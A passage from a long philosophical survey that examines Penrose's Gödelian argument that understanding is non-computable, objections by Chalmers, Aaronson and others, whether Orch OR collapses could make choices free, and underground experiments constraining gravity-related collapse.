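Penrose concedes that an unrecognisable but sound algorithm is logically possible, and says that Gödel could not rule it out either. He finds it implausible that natural selection would have produced one. The algorithm would have to handle questions that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle, since mathematicians can apply Gödel's theorem to those axioms, and answering such questions correctly did not help our ancestors survive. Penrose concludes that natural selection favoured a general capacity to understand, which people later applied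 to mathematics, and that this capacity is not computational.

Evolution may well have produced a general capacity, but a general capacity can be algorithmic. A program that learns from examples can apply what it has learned to problems its designers never considered. The evolutionary argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that understanding is non-computable, and Gödel's theorem was supposed to provide it.

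### Mathematicians make mistakes

Alan Turing rejected the Gödel argument in 1950 because it holds machines to a standard that people do not meet. Gödel's theorem limits systems that never make mistakes, and human mathematicians often make them. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes. His argument concerns what people could establish in principle, given enough time and care, and he thinks mathematicians judge their mistakes against this ideal.

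He also considers whether mathematicians could be computers that strive for a non-computable ideal. He admits that this may not seem unreasonable, but asks how mere computers could have access to such an ideal. They might not need much access, since an imperfect program, like Dennett's chess programs, can be very good at its task, and its designers can keep improving it.

At a symposium in Minnesota in May 2016, Penrose and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued about whether human understanding is non-computable. *Can computers become conscious?* contains Aaronson's notes and recollections of the discussion. He is very confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent to him too. He has no idea whether they remain consistent when set theorists add an axiom asserting that certain enormous infinite sets exist. He reaches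 these judgments by fallible trial and error, and Gödel's theorem does not stop a computer from doing the same.

Penrose replied that Aaronson had misunderstood him. He said his argument was about people's ability to move from a system they use to a stronger one that they had implicitly accepted by using it, not about mystically seeing that a system is consistent. A mathematician who trusts F should also trust G(F), and can add it to F as a new axiom.

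A program can also take this step, adding G(F) to F, then the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on. After infinitely many steps it can gather the results into one system and start again. But no program can continue through every possible stage, because no algorithm supplies a reliable name for each of them. Penrose takes this as a sign that human understanding is not mechanical. Chalmers had argued in 1990 that people face the same limit because they too are finite, and Aaronson adds that they can make mistakes about which names are reliable. Penrose's argument requires that people can continue where every program fails, and nobody has shown that they can.

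Aaronson also recalls raising an argument from *Shadows of the Mind* that the mathematical community converges on the truth even if individuals err. Aaronson doubted that set theorists converge in any way that a community of robots could not. Penrose again said he had been misunderstood, and time ran out.

### Can arithmetic vouch for itself?

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) challenges the usual reading of Gödel's work by arguing that Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for whole numbers, can prove its own consistency. Gödel showed that it cannot prove one particular formula, which amounts to "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction". Artemov gives a procedure that takes any given proof and produces a further proof, within Peano arithmetic, that the original does not end in the contradiction 0 = 1.

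The procedure works because any one proof contains only finitely many formulas, so their complexity has a limit. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its formulas at once, but it can define truth up to any fixed level of complexity. The procedure picks a high enough level and verifies that every line of the proof is true by that definition and that 0 = 1 is not. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the procedure always succeeds. Artemov concludes that machines can verify their own consistency, and that this refutes the Lucas–Penrose argument.

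That conclusion seems too strong. Artemov agrees that Gödel's formula remains unprovable in Peano arithmetic, and Penrose's argument needs only one such truth that people can recognize but the system cannot prove. Arithmetic can show that each given proof is free of contradiction, but concluding from this that no proof contains a contradiction is arguably a step that arithmetic cannot take. The result may change what logicians mean by a system proving its own consistency, but the older objections weaken Penrose's argument more.

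### "Suppose that I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which avoids the need to inspect F and recognise that it is sound. Chalmers was the only one of the nine commentators to discuss it in detail, and Penrose considers it the book's central new argument. A mathematician begins by supposing "I am F", which is short for "F captures every method of proof that people can in principle use". The reasoning then goes:

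1. My methods are sound. So if I am F, F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On my supposition the axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. I have just established that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If F captures all my methods, F can establish this as well.
5. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ can prove G(F′). This contradicts step 3.
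6. So I am not F, and I can repeat the reasoning for any other algorithm.

Chalmers found Penrose's argument free of the obvious flaws in earlier Gödel arguments. He read it as showing that people could not know that they are F, the formal system that captures their reasoning. That would still be awkward for supporters of artificial intelligence, since people could never discover their own algorithm. Penrose thinks the argument shows more, because it only requires someone to suppose that they are F.

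Chalmers traces the contradiction to step 1, where the mathematician is certain of being sound. Working from a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he shows that this certainty leads to a contradiction even for a reasoner that is not a computer. If a reasoner can do arithmetic, draws simple logical conclusions and knows what it believes, Gödel's technique yields a sentence S equivalent to "I do not believe S".

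The reasoner can work out that if it believed S, its beliefs would contradict each other, because it would know that it believed S and would also believe what S amounts to, that it does not believe S. If it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe S. But that conclusion is equivalent to S, so the reasoner now believes S, and its beliefs are contradictory.

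This reasoning does not assume that the reasoner runs an algorithm, so Chalmers thinks Penrose rejected the wrong assumption. He says people's reasoning may be sound, but they cannot know "unassailably" that it is.

Penrose replies that the contradiction arises only if there is no limit on what the reasoner may assert. His own argument concerns "P-sentences", each of which states that a particular program never halts. He imagines a reasoner, B, that asserts a P-sentence exactly when it is true. B can privately reflect that everything it asserts is true without contradiction. In B's case, the troublesome sentence S is not a P-sentence, so B never has to assert or deny it. Penrose compares this restriction with set theory, where mathematicians avoid paradox by not reasoning about the set of all sets.

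This shows that trusting one's own soundness need not be contradictory. But B avoids contradiction because it is non-computable. If the reasoner is a program that knows its own code, S becomes a P-sentence, because "I do not believe S" then means that the program will never print S, which is equivalent to saying that a certain search never halts. Such a program cannot be certain of its own soundness without contradiction, even if it restricts itself to P-sentences.

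Both sides can accept that a reasoner could be either a program that lacks this certainty or a non-computable being that has it. The argument then depends on whether mathematicians are certain in the required sense. Penrose thinks they must be, because the point of a proof is to create belief, and he warns that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were unsound. But Chalmers does not say that it is unsound. Science needs mathematicians to be reliable and to have good reason for confidence, but it doesn't need them to be unassailably certain about everything they could ever prove.

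The argument has persuaded few specialists, mainly because people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) also identifies this as the core objection.

### How far a sound argument would reach

Suppose Penrose is right about mathematical understanding. He still has to get from there to a collapse in the microtubules.

Penrose placed the non-computable process in collapse because known physics is incomplete there, but the completed theory may turn out to be computable. Existing models of gravitational collapse make the outcome random. In 1996 he called his reasons for expecting a non-computable theory "admittedly far from conclusive".

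A non-computable collapse might also make no difference to thought. Chalmers pointed out in 1990 that neurons could behave algorithmically even if electrons did not. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to favour microtubules over any other part of the brain, and Penrose said that his arguments did not depend on his original suggestion about where the process occurs.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin questioned whether anyone could observe that human understanding is non-computable, because some program could reproduce any finite record of what a person says and writes. Penrose replied that this objection would rule out every inference from data to physical theory, because astronomers also have only finitely many observations of the planets. Physicists call Newton's mechanics deterministic because its equations are, and they trust the equations because the theory passes other tests. They could establish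 non-computability in the same way, by testing a theory whose equations are non-computable. This is a fair answer, but Penrose does not have such a theory yet.

Penrose's argument also sets a very high standard for the missing theory of collapse. Suppose collapse worked like the halting box and could tell a brain whether any ordinary program halts. Programmers could then write programs that consult the box, and the earlier reasoning would show that none of these can determine which programs of the new kind halt. Penrose accepts that the theory must therefore go beyond a halting box, beyond a better box that covers the new programs, and so on without end. It is hard to see which precise law would be enough. If people could always outdo any definite law they trusted, this would count against Penrose's future physics as well as computers.

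The argument also does not directly apply to ordinary choices. Choosing between tea and coffee does not require judging whether a program halts, and someone could have non-computable mathematical insight but choose drinks by a simple algorithm. Penrose connects mathematical insight to ordinary choices by treating understanding as a mark of consciousness in general. Butterfield objected that "consciousness" may cover several independent things, so a being could have mathematical thoughts without any felt qualities.

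*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) points out that Orch OR identifies experience with the non-computable collapse, while the state left afterwards is computable. It is therefore unclear, even within the theory, how the collapse could contribute information to the memory or deliberation involved in choice.

Chalmers thinks Penrose conflates three questions, namely what it takes to simulate a brain's behaviour, to produce experience and to explain experience. The Gödel argument addresses only simulation. Aaronson makes a similar point about the halting box, which seems to him just as "robotic" as an ordinary computer. He does not see how upgrading the brain's hardware would make consciousness less mysterious.

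### Machines that prove theorems

Computers have become much better at mathematics than Penrose's view seemed to allow. In June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided an AI model to a complete proof, in the proof-checking language Lean, of a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The model wrote 1.2 million lines of code in three weeks. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, observes that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and can discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people, although nobody built in any special capacity for self-reference. This counts heavily against Penrose's 1996 prediction that no computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently and intelligently as the robot mathematician he invented for *Shadows of the Mind*. It also weakens the intuition that difficult mathematics requires something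 non-computable. But it doesn't settle the Gödel argument, because Gödel's theorem doesn't limit how many theorems a computer can prove. Lean checks proofs within a fixed formal system, which has its own Gödel sentence, and no finite collection of proofs can show whether human understanding can in principle do more than any algorithm. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems and proofs were always the residue of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding. Penrose might agree, but even if understanding is what matters most in mathematics, it could still be computable.

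Even if the Gödel argument failed, classical computers would not be conscious under Orch OR, because the theory also requires orchestrated collapses. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, accordingly classify the Gödelian and quantum objections to digital consciousness separately. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, conclude that quantum theories such as Orch OR rule out consciousness in current AI systems, which run on classical bits, but leave it possible in principle for machines that run on qubits. Under Orch OR, such a machine would also have to undergo orchestrated collapses.

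## Whether a non-computable collapse would make choices free

Suppose Penrose is right that human understanding is non-computable, and that a non-computable law selects the outcome of each collapse in the microtubules. Hameroff concludes that choices made this way are neither random nor algorithmically determined. That leaves open whether someone ordering in a café would control her order, so that it depended on her and her reasons. We can ask this without deciding what, if anything, a collapse feels like.

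### Rewinding the universe

Libertarians about free will hold that people sometimes act freely, and that they could not if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything they did. They therefore need some choices to be undetermined, which raises an objection about luck. Suppose the woman orders tea, but could have ordered coffee with exactly the same thirst, memories and preferences. Then nothing about her explains why she ordered tea instead of coffee, so her choice looks like luck.

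The philosopher Peter van Inwagen developed this objection in 2000 with a thought experiment. Alice freely chooses to tell the truth rather than lie. God then repeatedly returns the universe to its exact state one minute before she told the truth and lets it run again. If nothing determined her choice, she will sometimes lie. Suppose that after 1,001 replays Alice has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. Van Inwagen says, in a passage quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism*, that we would become convinced that the outcome of the next replay is "a matter of chance". The original choice began from the same state as the replays, so it seems to have been a matter of chance too. Van Inwagen still believes that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, which is why he calls free will a mystery.

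*The replay argument against agential control* (Pruss, 2022) also considers the possibilities that Alice makes the same choice in every replay and that the proportion of truthful answers never settles. A proportion that never settled would not show that Alice was in control, even though it might seem to avoid both determinism and chance. If she told the truth once, lied twice, told the truth four times, lied eight times, and so on, the proportion of truthful answers would swing for ever between about a third and two thirds. A very short program could produce this pattern, and the swings would have nothing to do with her reasons.

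Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would count as exercises of free will. If a decay box in the woman's motor cortex settled her order, nobody would call it her free choice. Libertarians have to explain how an undetermined choice differs from the box's output.

### Trying to do two things at once

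Robert Kane, one of the best-known recent libertarians, offers an answer. He does not require every free act to be undetermined. People often act from a settled character, and he thinks they can be responsible for those acts if earlier, undetermined choices helped to form it. He calls these choices "self-forming actions" and thinks they happen when someone is torn. In his main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley and has to decide whether to stop and call for help. Kane says she is trying to make both choices at once. Each effort gets in the way of the other, and quantum randomness in her brain leaves it open which one succeeds.

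Kane answers the luck objection by arguing that people are responsible for succeeding at what they were trying to do, even if chance might have made them fail. Suppose a man swings his arm at a glass table, meaning to break it, and random events in his nerves make the force of the blow uncertain. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that chance did it. Likewise, whether the businesswoman stops or walks on, she will have succeeded at something she was trying to do for her own reasons.

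This does separate her from someone with a decay box in the motor cortex, whose hand might do something its owner was not trying to do. But it doesn't explain why one effort succeeded rather than the other. If God replayed the scene, she would sometimes stop and sometimes walk on, after making the same two efforts. The philosopher Derk Pereboom objects that the agent disappears at the point where something has to settle the decision. Kane concedes that indeterminism reduces her control over each outcome, but thinks she keeps enough control.

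The physics of Kane's proposal is also unclear. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* considers a simple version, in which she finishes weighing her options, her two intentions form a superposition, and a collapse selects one. Kane prefers a longer process in which her continuing efforts produce many random nudges, partly to answer the luck objection. But people torn between two options often think of a third, such as phoning the police while walking to the meeting. It is hard to see how she could start working out this option's consequences while her first two intentions were in superposition.

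Orch OR supplies the repeated collapses that Kane needs, since three seconds of hesitation would contain about 120 of them. As a made-up example, suppose that the woman in the café slightly prefers tea, that each collapse independently has a 55 per cent chance of favouring it, and that the majority determines her order. With a single collapse, she would order tea in 55 per cent of replays. With 121 collapses she would do so in about 87 per cent, and with 1,001 in more than 99.9 per cent. As the number of collapses grows, her order follows her reasons more closely and depends less on chance.

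Chance could also come earlier in a decision. An objection on the same Peped page is that van Inwagen takes indeterminism to result directly in actions. If chance only influenced which options came to mind, the woman could still choose among them on the basis of her reasons. Dennett described a model of this kind in 1978. Orch OR reverses this sequence within each conscious moment, with her reasons shaping the weights first and the collapse coming last. Hameroff could say that early collapses bring options to mind and later ones help to weigh them, because each collapse sets the starting conditions for the next. But the last collapse would still settle which drink she ordered, unless nearly all the weight was already on one.

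### Three boxes in one head

The undetermined events discussed so far have been random, but Hameroff claims that Penrose's non-computable influence is different. To see whether it would make a choice free, suppose that the woman's brain uses one of the three toy devices whenever tea and coffee seem equally good to her, with "left" meaning tea and "right" meaning coffee.

If we replay the morning many times, the rule box shows the same digit of π each time, so she always orders the same drink. With the decay box, she orders tea about half the time. The halting box also gives the same result in every replay, because whether a given program halts never changes, so for any one choice it works just like the rule box.

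If she remembers that the tea here is always stewed, the memory may settle her choice, and then her brain does not need the box. But if the options remain equally good, her choice depends on whether the box shows "left" or "right". That is determined by a digit of π, the decay of an atom or the behaviour of a computer program, depending on the case, and not by her reasons.

The usual arguments that determinism rules out free will do not involve computability. Allori and Bricmont present one with two premises, that people act freely only if they control their actions and that they do not control them if determinism is true. Van Inwagen defended the second premise by arguing that, under determinism, our actions follow from the laws of nature and events before our birth, neither of which is up to us. This would also hold if collapse followed a deterministic but non-computable law.

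Allori and Bricmont report a similar argument about chance. If a writer has a 40 per cent chance of typing one sentence and a 60 per cent chance of typing another, the future is open, but the laws, not the writer, govern which sentence appears. Hameroff needs Penrose's law to avoid both arguments, but one or the other applies even to a non-computable law. If the complete state of the world, including the fine geometry of space-time, settles the outcome of a collapse, every replay will go the same way. If it doesn't, replays can differ and the luck objection applies.

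Non-computability could help with some choices. Suppose someone asks the woman whether a program halts, and a process in her brain reliably gives the right answer for any program. She would respond to reasons that every computer sometimes misses, which is roughly the power Penrose attributes to mathematicians. But this benefit would come from the reliability of the process, and would be just as great if the process were fully determined. The process also wouldn't help her make a close choice between two drinks, where there is no right answer to find.

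### The Born-rule dilemma

A non-computable influence that did respond to the woman's reasons would avoid the problem with the boxes, but it would conflict with the Born rule. In the earlier example, her reasons have already shaped the weights in her quantum state, which give tea a 36 per cent chance. The influence would either leave that chance unchanged or alter it.

Suppose Penrose's law respects the figure, so that on 100 mornings with the same weights she orders tea about 36 times. Her control could perhaps lie in which mornings the law selects, but the Born rule limits that selection too. It requires tea on about 36 per cent of both rainy and dry mornings, because the quantum state was the same. Suppose half the mornings are rainy, and the law selects tea on 30 of those and only 6 of the dry ones. The total is still 36, but she orders tea on 60 per cent of rainy mornings and 12 per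 cent of dry ones, which violates the rule.

The same argument applies to her mood, a resolution to give up coffee or anything else about her that someone could record. If any of these changes the weights before the collapse, the Born rule holds with the new weights, but the change comes from the Schrödinger equation and the non-computable influence adds nothing. If it changes the selection without changing the weights, the Born rule fails. An influence that obeys the rule in every group therefore cannot respond to her recordable reasons beyond what the weights already include.

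The collapse could still follow a hidden non-computable pattern, though Aaronson explains in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that, on the standard view, quantum outcomes have no such pattern. If there were one, it would have as little to do with the woman's reasons as the entries of the halting box do.

Now suppose that the influence departs from the Born rule and raises the chance of tea from 36 to 40 per cent. Quantum mechanics would be measurably wrong. About 1,300 choices with identical weights would show this with reasonable confidence, though nobody can put a brain in the same quantum state 1,300 times.

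*On the causal efficacy of qualia* accepts that this result applies to its own suggestion that experience guides quantum outcomes. It compares the influence of experience to railway points that switch a train between tracks. Someone tracing a train's route would find it on a lawful track all the way, but someone counting the trains on each track could still notice a bias towards one of them.

Departures from the Born rule could also allow faster-than-light signals, an objection Aaronson raises to the idea that a person's will could bias quantum events. Even a bias that nobody can steer could allow signalling if the sender can choose which process her particles go through. Suppose two people share 1,000 entangled pairs of electrons, and orchestrated collapses give "up" 60 per cent of the time for the sender's electrons, while ordinary detectors give it 50 per cent of the time. The receiver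 then measures "down" about 600 times if she puts her electrons through orchestrated collapses, and about 500 times if she uses an ordinary detector. Chance usually shifts such a count by only about 16, so the receiver could tell which she had chosen, however far away she was.

Hameroff and Penrose could avoid this by restricting the departures to superpositions that lie wholly inside one brain and are not entangled with anything outside it. Their theory already requires the microtubules to be isolated. But they would then have to add a clause to the law that rules out departures whenever there is outside entanglement, however weak, and the only obvious reason to add it is to prevent the signals.

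### Can a quantum state weigh options?

Control also requires something to weigh the options, which in Orch OR happens largely in the quantum phase before collapse. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* examines whether a quantum system could do this. It counts a system as an agent only if it can model its surroundings, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose someone must choose between walking to campus and taking the bus, with an 80 per cent chance of rain. If getting wet counts for −10 and exercise for +5, walking scores −5 in the rain and +5 if it stays dry, so its expected utility is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3. If the bus scores higher, an agent should be able to choose it.

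To do this, the agent has to copy information from its surroundings into a model, and then copy the model for each action it considers. The "no-cloning" theorem forbids such copying for unknown quantum states. Suppose a machine can copy an electron that is definitely up, producing (up, up), and one that is definitely down, producing (down, down). Quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that what the machine does to "up" and to "down" fixes what it does to any combination of them. Given the state 0.6·(up) + 0.8·(down), the machine therefore produces

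0.6·(up, up) + 0.8·(down, down)

Vertical detectors would always give matching readings for these two electrons. But two true copies of the original would be independent, and would give different readings about 46 per cent of the time. So the machine has not copied the state.

Imperfect copying is possible, but it does not help much. The best machine that works equally well on every state turns one spin into two copies, each with a fidelity of 5/6, so each would pass a test for being the original five times in six. With more copies the fidelity falls towards 2/3, while a random guess has a fidelity of 1/2. The agent could instead remove the original state from its surroundings, but then its model would describe something no longer there.

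Even an unlimited supply of identical states would not solve the problem. The agent could try a different action on each of two copies, but linearity rules out an operation that would then apply the better action to a third. An operation that chooses correctly when one action clearly succeeds and the other clearly fails will apply a mixture of the two in less clear cases. In one worked example, leaving a state alone would give a 75 per cent match to the agent's goal, and flipping it would give 25 per cent. Deliberating gave 62.5 per cent, so the agent would have done better to leave the state alone without deliberating.

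These difficulties disappear if the agent knows in advance which set of distinct alternatives the states will come from, such as plain "up" and "down". Decoherence gives everyday objects definite alternatives of this sort, so ordinary brains can copy and compare information.

Orch OR has no explicit account of deliberation, so the paper examines what seems to be the theory's most natural reading, in which a quantum system deliberates about classical surroundings. If nothing in the microtubules fixes which alternatives the inputs come from, the system cannot copy its model of those surroundings. If something does fix them and the computation uses only those alternatives, a classical computation could do the same job, so the quantum one seems redundant. If the computation also uses superposition, Hameroff and Penrose have to explain how an isolated quantum system stores information about the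 classical alternatives.

Hameroff and Penrose may well have an answer to part of this. Synaptic inputs are classical, and the two states of a tubulin might provide the fixed alternatives. "Redundant" also seems too strong, because a quantum computer can start with ordinary data, end with an ordinary answer and still gain speed from superposition in between. The proofs also don't cover collapse, which Hameroff and Penrose say makes the final selection. The third condition has little bearing on cases where neither drink is clearly better. It is still reasonable to ask them what the quantum phase contributes to weighing reasons.

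The paper leaves open a hybrid theory, in which agency is classical and consciousness is quantum, but objects that such a theory would have to explain how the two exchange information. The theory also has a problem with free will. If ordinary neurons compare tea with coffee, a collapse that only registers the result does not control what the person orders, and a collapse that breaks a tie faces the luck objection again.

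### Control without an open future

Compatibilists think that people can act freely even if determinism is true. Allori and Bricmont describe compatibilism as the view that a free action has the right kind of cause, namely the agent's own desires, beliefs and intentions. They add that this notion of freedom requires determinism, though many compatibilists say only that determinism doesn't rule freedom out. In an influential 1998 version, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsible people act from a process that can recognise and respond to reasons. If the woman would have ordered coffee on hearing that the tea had run out, that is evidence that she controls her order. She does not also need to have been able to order coffee with all her reasons unchanged.

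In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. In a version of his example, a neuroscientist has secretly put a device in the woman's brain that will make her order tea if she shows any sign of choosing coffee. She orders tea for her own reasons, and the device does nothing. She could not have ordered coffee, yet the order seems to be her own. Kane and others replied that if her choice is undetermined until she makes it, the device cannot reliably predict it from any earlier sign. The example may therefore assume the determinism that libertarians reject.

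If compatibilists are right, free will does not need a non-computable collapse. Anna, whose chip settles close decisions with pseudo-random numbers, could have as much control as Beth, whose microtubules settle them, if both respond equally well to reasons. A compatibilist could accept Orch OR as an account of how brains work, but would judge its contribution to free will by how well it lets people respond to reasons. If incompatibilists are right, Hameroff needs an undetermined choice that is also under the chooser's control, and non-computability does not provide one.

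### Unpredictable choices

Aaronson treats unpredictability as a separate condition of freedom, one that scientists can investigate without settling the metaphysics. He is interested in what he calls "Knightian freedom", in which a choice would have no known odds. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty without any. The decay box lacks this kind of freedom because, although nobody can predict what it will show, the odds are known to be even.

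This gives Aaronson an answer to the claim that every event must be either determined or random. If "random" means having definite probabilities, an event could be neither, because it could be undetermined by the past and still have no definite probabilities. He explores the idea that such freedom could come from the initial conditions of the universe, without any change to the laws of physics.

Aaronson thinks unpredictability is necessary for free will but not sufficient. To see why unpredictability might matter, suppose a machine writes down the woman's order every morning and seals it in an envelope, which she opens after ordering. The prediction is always right. Some compatibilists would say she is still free, because she orders what she wants for her own reasons. Others could accept determinism in principle and still think a working machine like this would undermine her freedom.

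Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* replies that being predictable does not make someone unfree, and notes that Aaronson had admitted as much. In its "Toddler Test", a toddler answers "no" to every question precisely to exercise free will. The answers are predictable but freely chosen, though nobody can predict when the toddler will stop.

Orch OR would not clearly provide Knightian freedom. If the collapses follow the Born rule, a forecaster who could read the weights in the woman's brain would bet on coffee every morning and be right 64 per cent of the time. Perhaps no computer could do better, but the odds would be known, and Aaronson does not count events with known statistics as free. If the collapses departed from the Born rule in ways that had no fixed odds, they might count as free, but then quantum mechanics would be wrong.

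Unpredictability does not bring control either, as Aaronson's "gerbil objection" illustrates. In his example, a computer program makes some of its decisions by consulting a gerbil in a box. If nobody can predict the gerbil, nobody can predict the program, but it would be odd to say that the gerbil had given the program free will. A natural reply is that the gerbil is separate from the program's reasoning and could be swapped for any other source of unpredictable signals without much effect. A collapse that only breaks ties between tea and coffee would be separable in the same way. To avoid the comparison with the gerbil, Hameroff would have to show that collapses do some of the weighing of options themselves.

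## Physical evidence on gravity-related collapse and on microtubules

Orch OR requires that gravity collapse large superpositions and that microtubules in a living brain stay in superposition until it does. Experiments can test both claims without settling anything about free will or the explanatory gap. Physicists have tested one version of the gravity claim with detectors deep underground. The evidence supporters cite for the microtubule claim comes mostly from experiments on purified protein under ultraviolet light and on anaesthetised rodents.

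### Why collapse might make matter glow

The most direct test of E = ħ/t would put a fairly heavy object in two places at once, isolate it and check whether the superposition ended after the predicted time t. In 2003 William Marshall, Christoph Simon, Penrose and Dik Bouwmeester proposed such a test using a mirror weighing about 10⁻¹² kilograms. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, calculated that the mirror's superposition should last between 2 and 13 milliseconds.

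Nobody can yet test gravity-related collapse directly by keeping a heavy enough object in a wide enough superposition for long enough. Physicists have put rubidium atoms in superpositions half a metre wide, but each atom weighs only about 10⁻²⁵ kilograms. They have also put molecules about 300 times as heavy in superpositions hundreds of nanometres wide. An experiment with diamonds put about 10¹⁶ atoms in a superposition, but it lasted only about 10⁻¹² seconds.

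Donadi and colleagues therefore looked for a side effect of collapse. Penrose's formula gives the lifetime of a superposition but not the way its state changes as it collapses. Diósi supplied an equation for that change, in which the fuzziness he proposed in the gravitational field acts as a constant random disturbance. This disturbance destroys large superpositions and also gives all particles tiny random kicks, even those already in one place. Charged particles radiate when they accelerate, so ordinary matter should constantly emit faint X-rays and gamma rays.

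The brightness depends on how tightly the theory packs the mass of each nucleus. If nuclei were points, E would be infinite and every superposition would collapse at once, so both Diósi and Penrose spread the mass over some distance, R₀. Diósi treats R₀ as a new constant for experiments to determine. Penrose takes it from the quantum state of the nucleus, which in a solid depends on the material and its temperature. In either case, the radiation is proportional to

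N² × Nₐ / R₀³

where N is the number of protons in each nucleus and Nₐ is the number of atoms. Halving R₀ makes the glow eight times as bright. The N² appears because the protons in a nucleus move together and their waves add up, just as two charges moving in step emit four times the power of one. At the energies Donadi and colleagues studied, each electron radiates independently, so the electrons of a germanium atom contribute 32 units against 32² = 1,024 from its nucleus. Donadi and colleagues left the electrons out.

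The kicks should also heat matter. If R₀ were the width of a proton, about 10⁻¹⁵ metres, a gas would warm by nearly nine degrees a day, which does not happen. Radiation is a more robust test, because adding a kind of friction to the equation could stop the warming, but the particles would still jitter and radiate.

### The search under Gran Sasso

The detector was a germanium crystal, eight centimetres across and eight long, in a laboratory beneath the Gran Sasso mountains in Italy. The rock overhead blocks all but about a millionth of the cosmic rays that reach the surface. Lead and copper shielded the crystal from radioactivity in the rock, and 62 kilograms of copper around it added more matter that should emit the predicted radiation.

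Over about 62 days in 2014 and 2015, the team recorded 576 events in the energy range they analyzed. Their simulation of known radioactive contamination predicted 506. The other 70 could come from contamination the simulation missed, and the team did not present them as a signal.

In a germanium crystal cooled with liquid nitrogen, each nucleus spreads over about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres. If R₀ has this value, as Penrose proposed, the formula used by Donadi and colleagues predicts about 144,000 extra events, but their data are compatible with little more than 100. They concluded, with 95 per cent probability, that R₀ must be greater than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value, and wrote that his proposal, "in the present formulation, is ruled out".

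That wording was too broad, and three of the same physicists, including Diósi, joined two others to narrow it. In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) explain that the search excluded only the combination of Diósi's equation with Penrose's value for R₀. Diósi's equation remains possible with a larger R₀, and Penrose's formula for the lifetime remains possible with a different equation. No experiment has yet tested the formula by itself.

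Two larger experiments have since raised the limit on R₀. The Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium experiment, put it at about 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. Majorana's own figure is 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres because it uses a different definition of E. The strongest limit, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres at 95 per cent confidence, comes from XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, which found no significant excess. The predicted radiation falls with the cube of R₀, so the most that Diósi's equation can still produce is nearly 600 times fainter than the Gran Sasso result allowed.

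An R₀ of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres is wider than an atom, so Diósi's equation would have to treat the mass of each nucleus as if it were spread over neighbouring atoms. Donadi and colleagues had already objected that a freely chosen R₀ has no connection with the actual distribution of matter or with gravity.

### Can Penrose avoid the limit?

Penrose has said that his version produces neither heating nor radiation. He distrusts the random kicks partly because they would let matter gain energy from nowhere. Curceanu and colleagues agree that his argument by itself predicts no radiation. That argument lacks an equation for collapse, and *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) proposes one based on his mechanism. The proposed law has no universal random disturbance to kick particles, so they emit no photons and the underground limits do not apply to it.

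However, Donadi and colleagues derived Diósi's equation from Penrose's formula by adding only the assumption that collapse has no memory, which Penrose had also made in his paper with Howl and Fuentes. If the derivation is right, Penrose must give up that assumption to avoid predicting the radiation, and he has not published a full replacement. His position is consistent with the searches for this radiation, but mainly because it makes no prediction that they could contradict.

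One can also keep the random disturbance but weaken its high-frequency part, which would remove the energetic photons. Curceanu and colleagues accept this possibility but insist that anyone who proposes it must specify how much weaker that part is and check the figure against experiments on heating and on tiny forces at lower frequencies.

In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, working with Diósi, Curceanu and others, applied the Gran Sasso result to Orch OR. They found the theory highly implausible if it follows the simplest equation for gravity-related collapse. McQueen replied in 2023 that they had refuted that variant, but that Hameroff and Penrose had never held it.

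By a rough calculation, a large R₀ would badly damage the theory. The estimate of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins assumes compact nuclei. If their mass is spread over a distance much greater than they move, the two positions overlap almost completely and E falls roughly with the cube of the spread. At the Gran Sasso limit, a 25-millisecond collapse would need about 2 × 10²³ tubulins, 10¹³ times the original estimate, but a human brain contains only about 10²⁰.

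Penrose cannot avoid this problem by rejecting Diósi's equation, because the problem comes from E itself. If he uses his own value for R₀, and nuclei in tubulin spread only as far as they do in cold germanium, collapse would need about 1.6 × 10²⁰ tubulins, more than a whole brain contains. Nuclei in a warm protein probably spread further, which would raise the number. Moving whole proteins by a nanometre would lower it to something like 10¹⁴, but Hameroff and Penrose have disowned movements of that kind.

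### How long a superposition could last in a neuron

Gravity can end a superposition only if nothing else ends it first, and in a cell the obvious risk is decoherence. In 2000, Tegmark estimated that decoherence in a microtubule would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds. He considered a pulse of electric charge travelling along the microtubule in a superposition of two positions tens of nanometres apart. The force on ions in the surrounding water depends on where the pulse is, so they soon start to move differently in the two cases. The surroundings then carry a record of the pulse's position, and the superposition is no longer usable.

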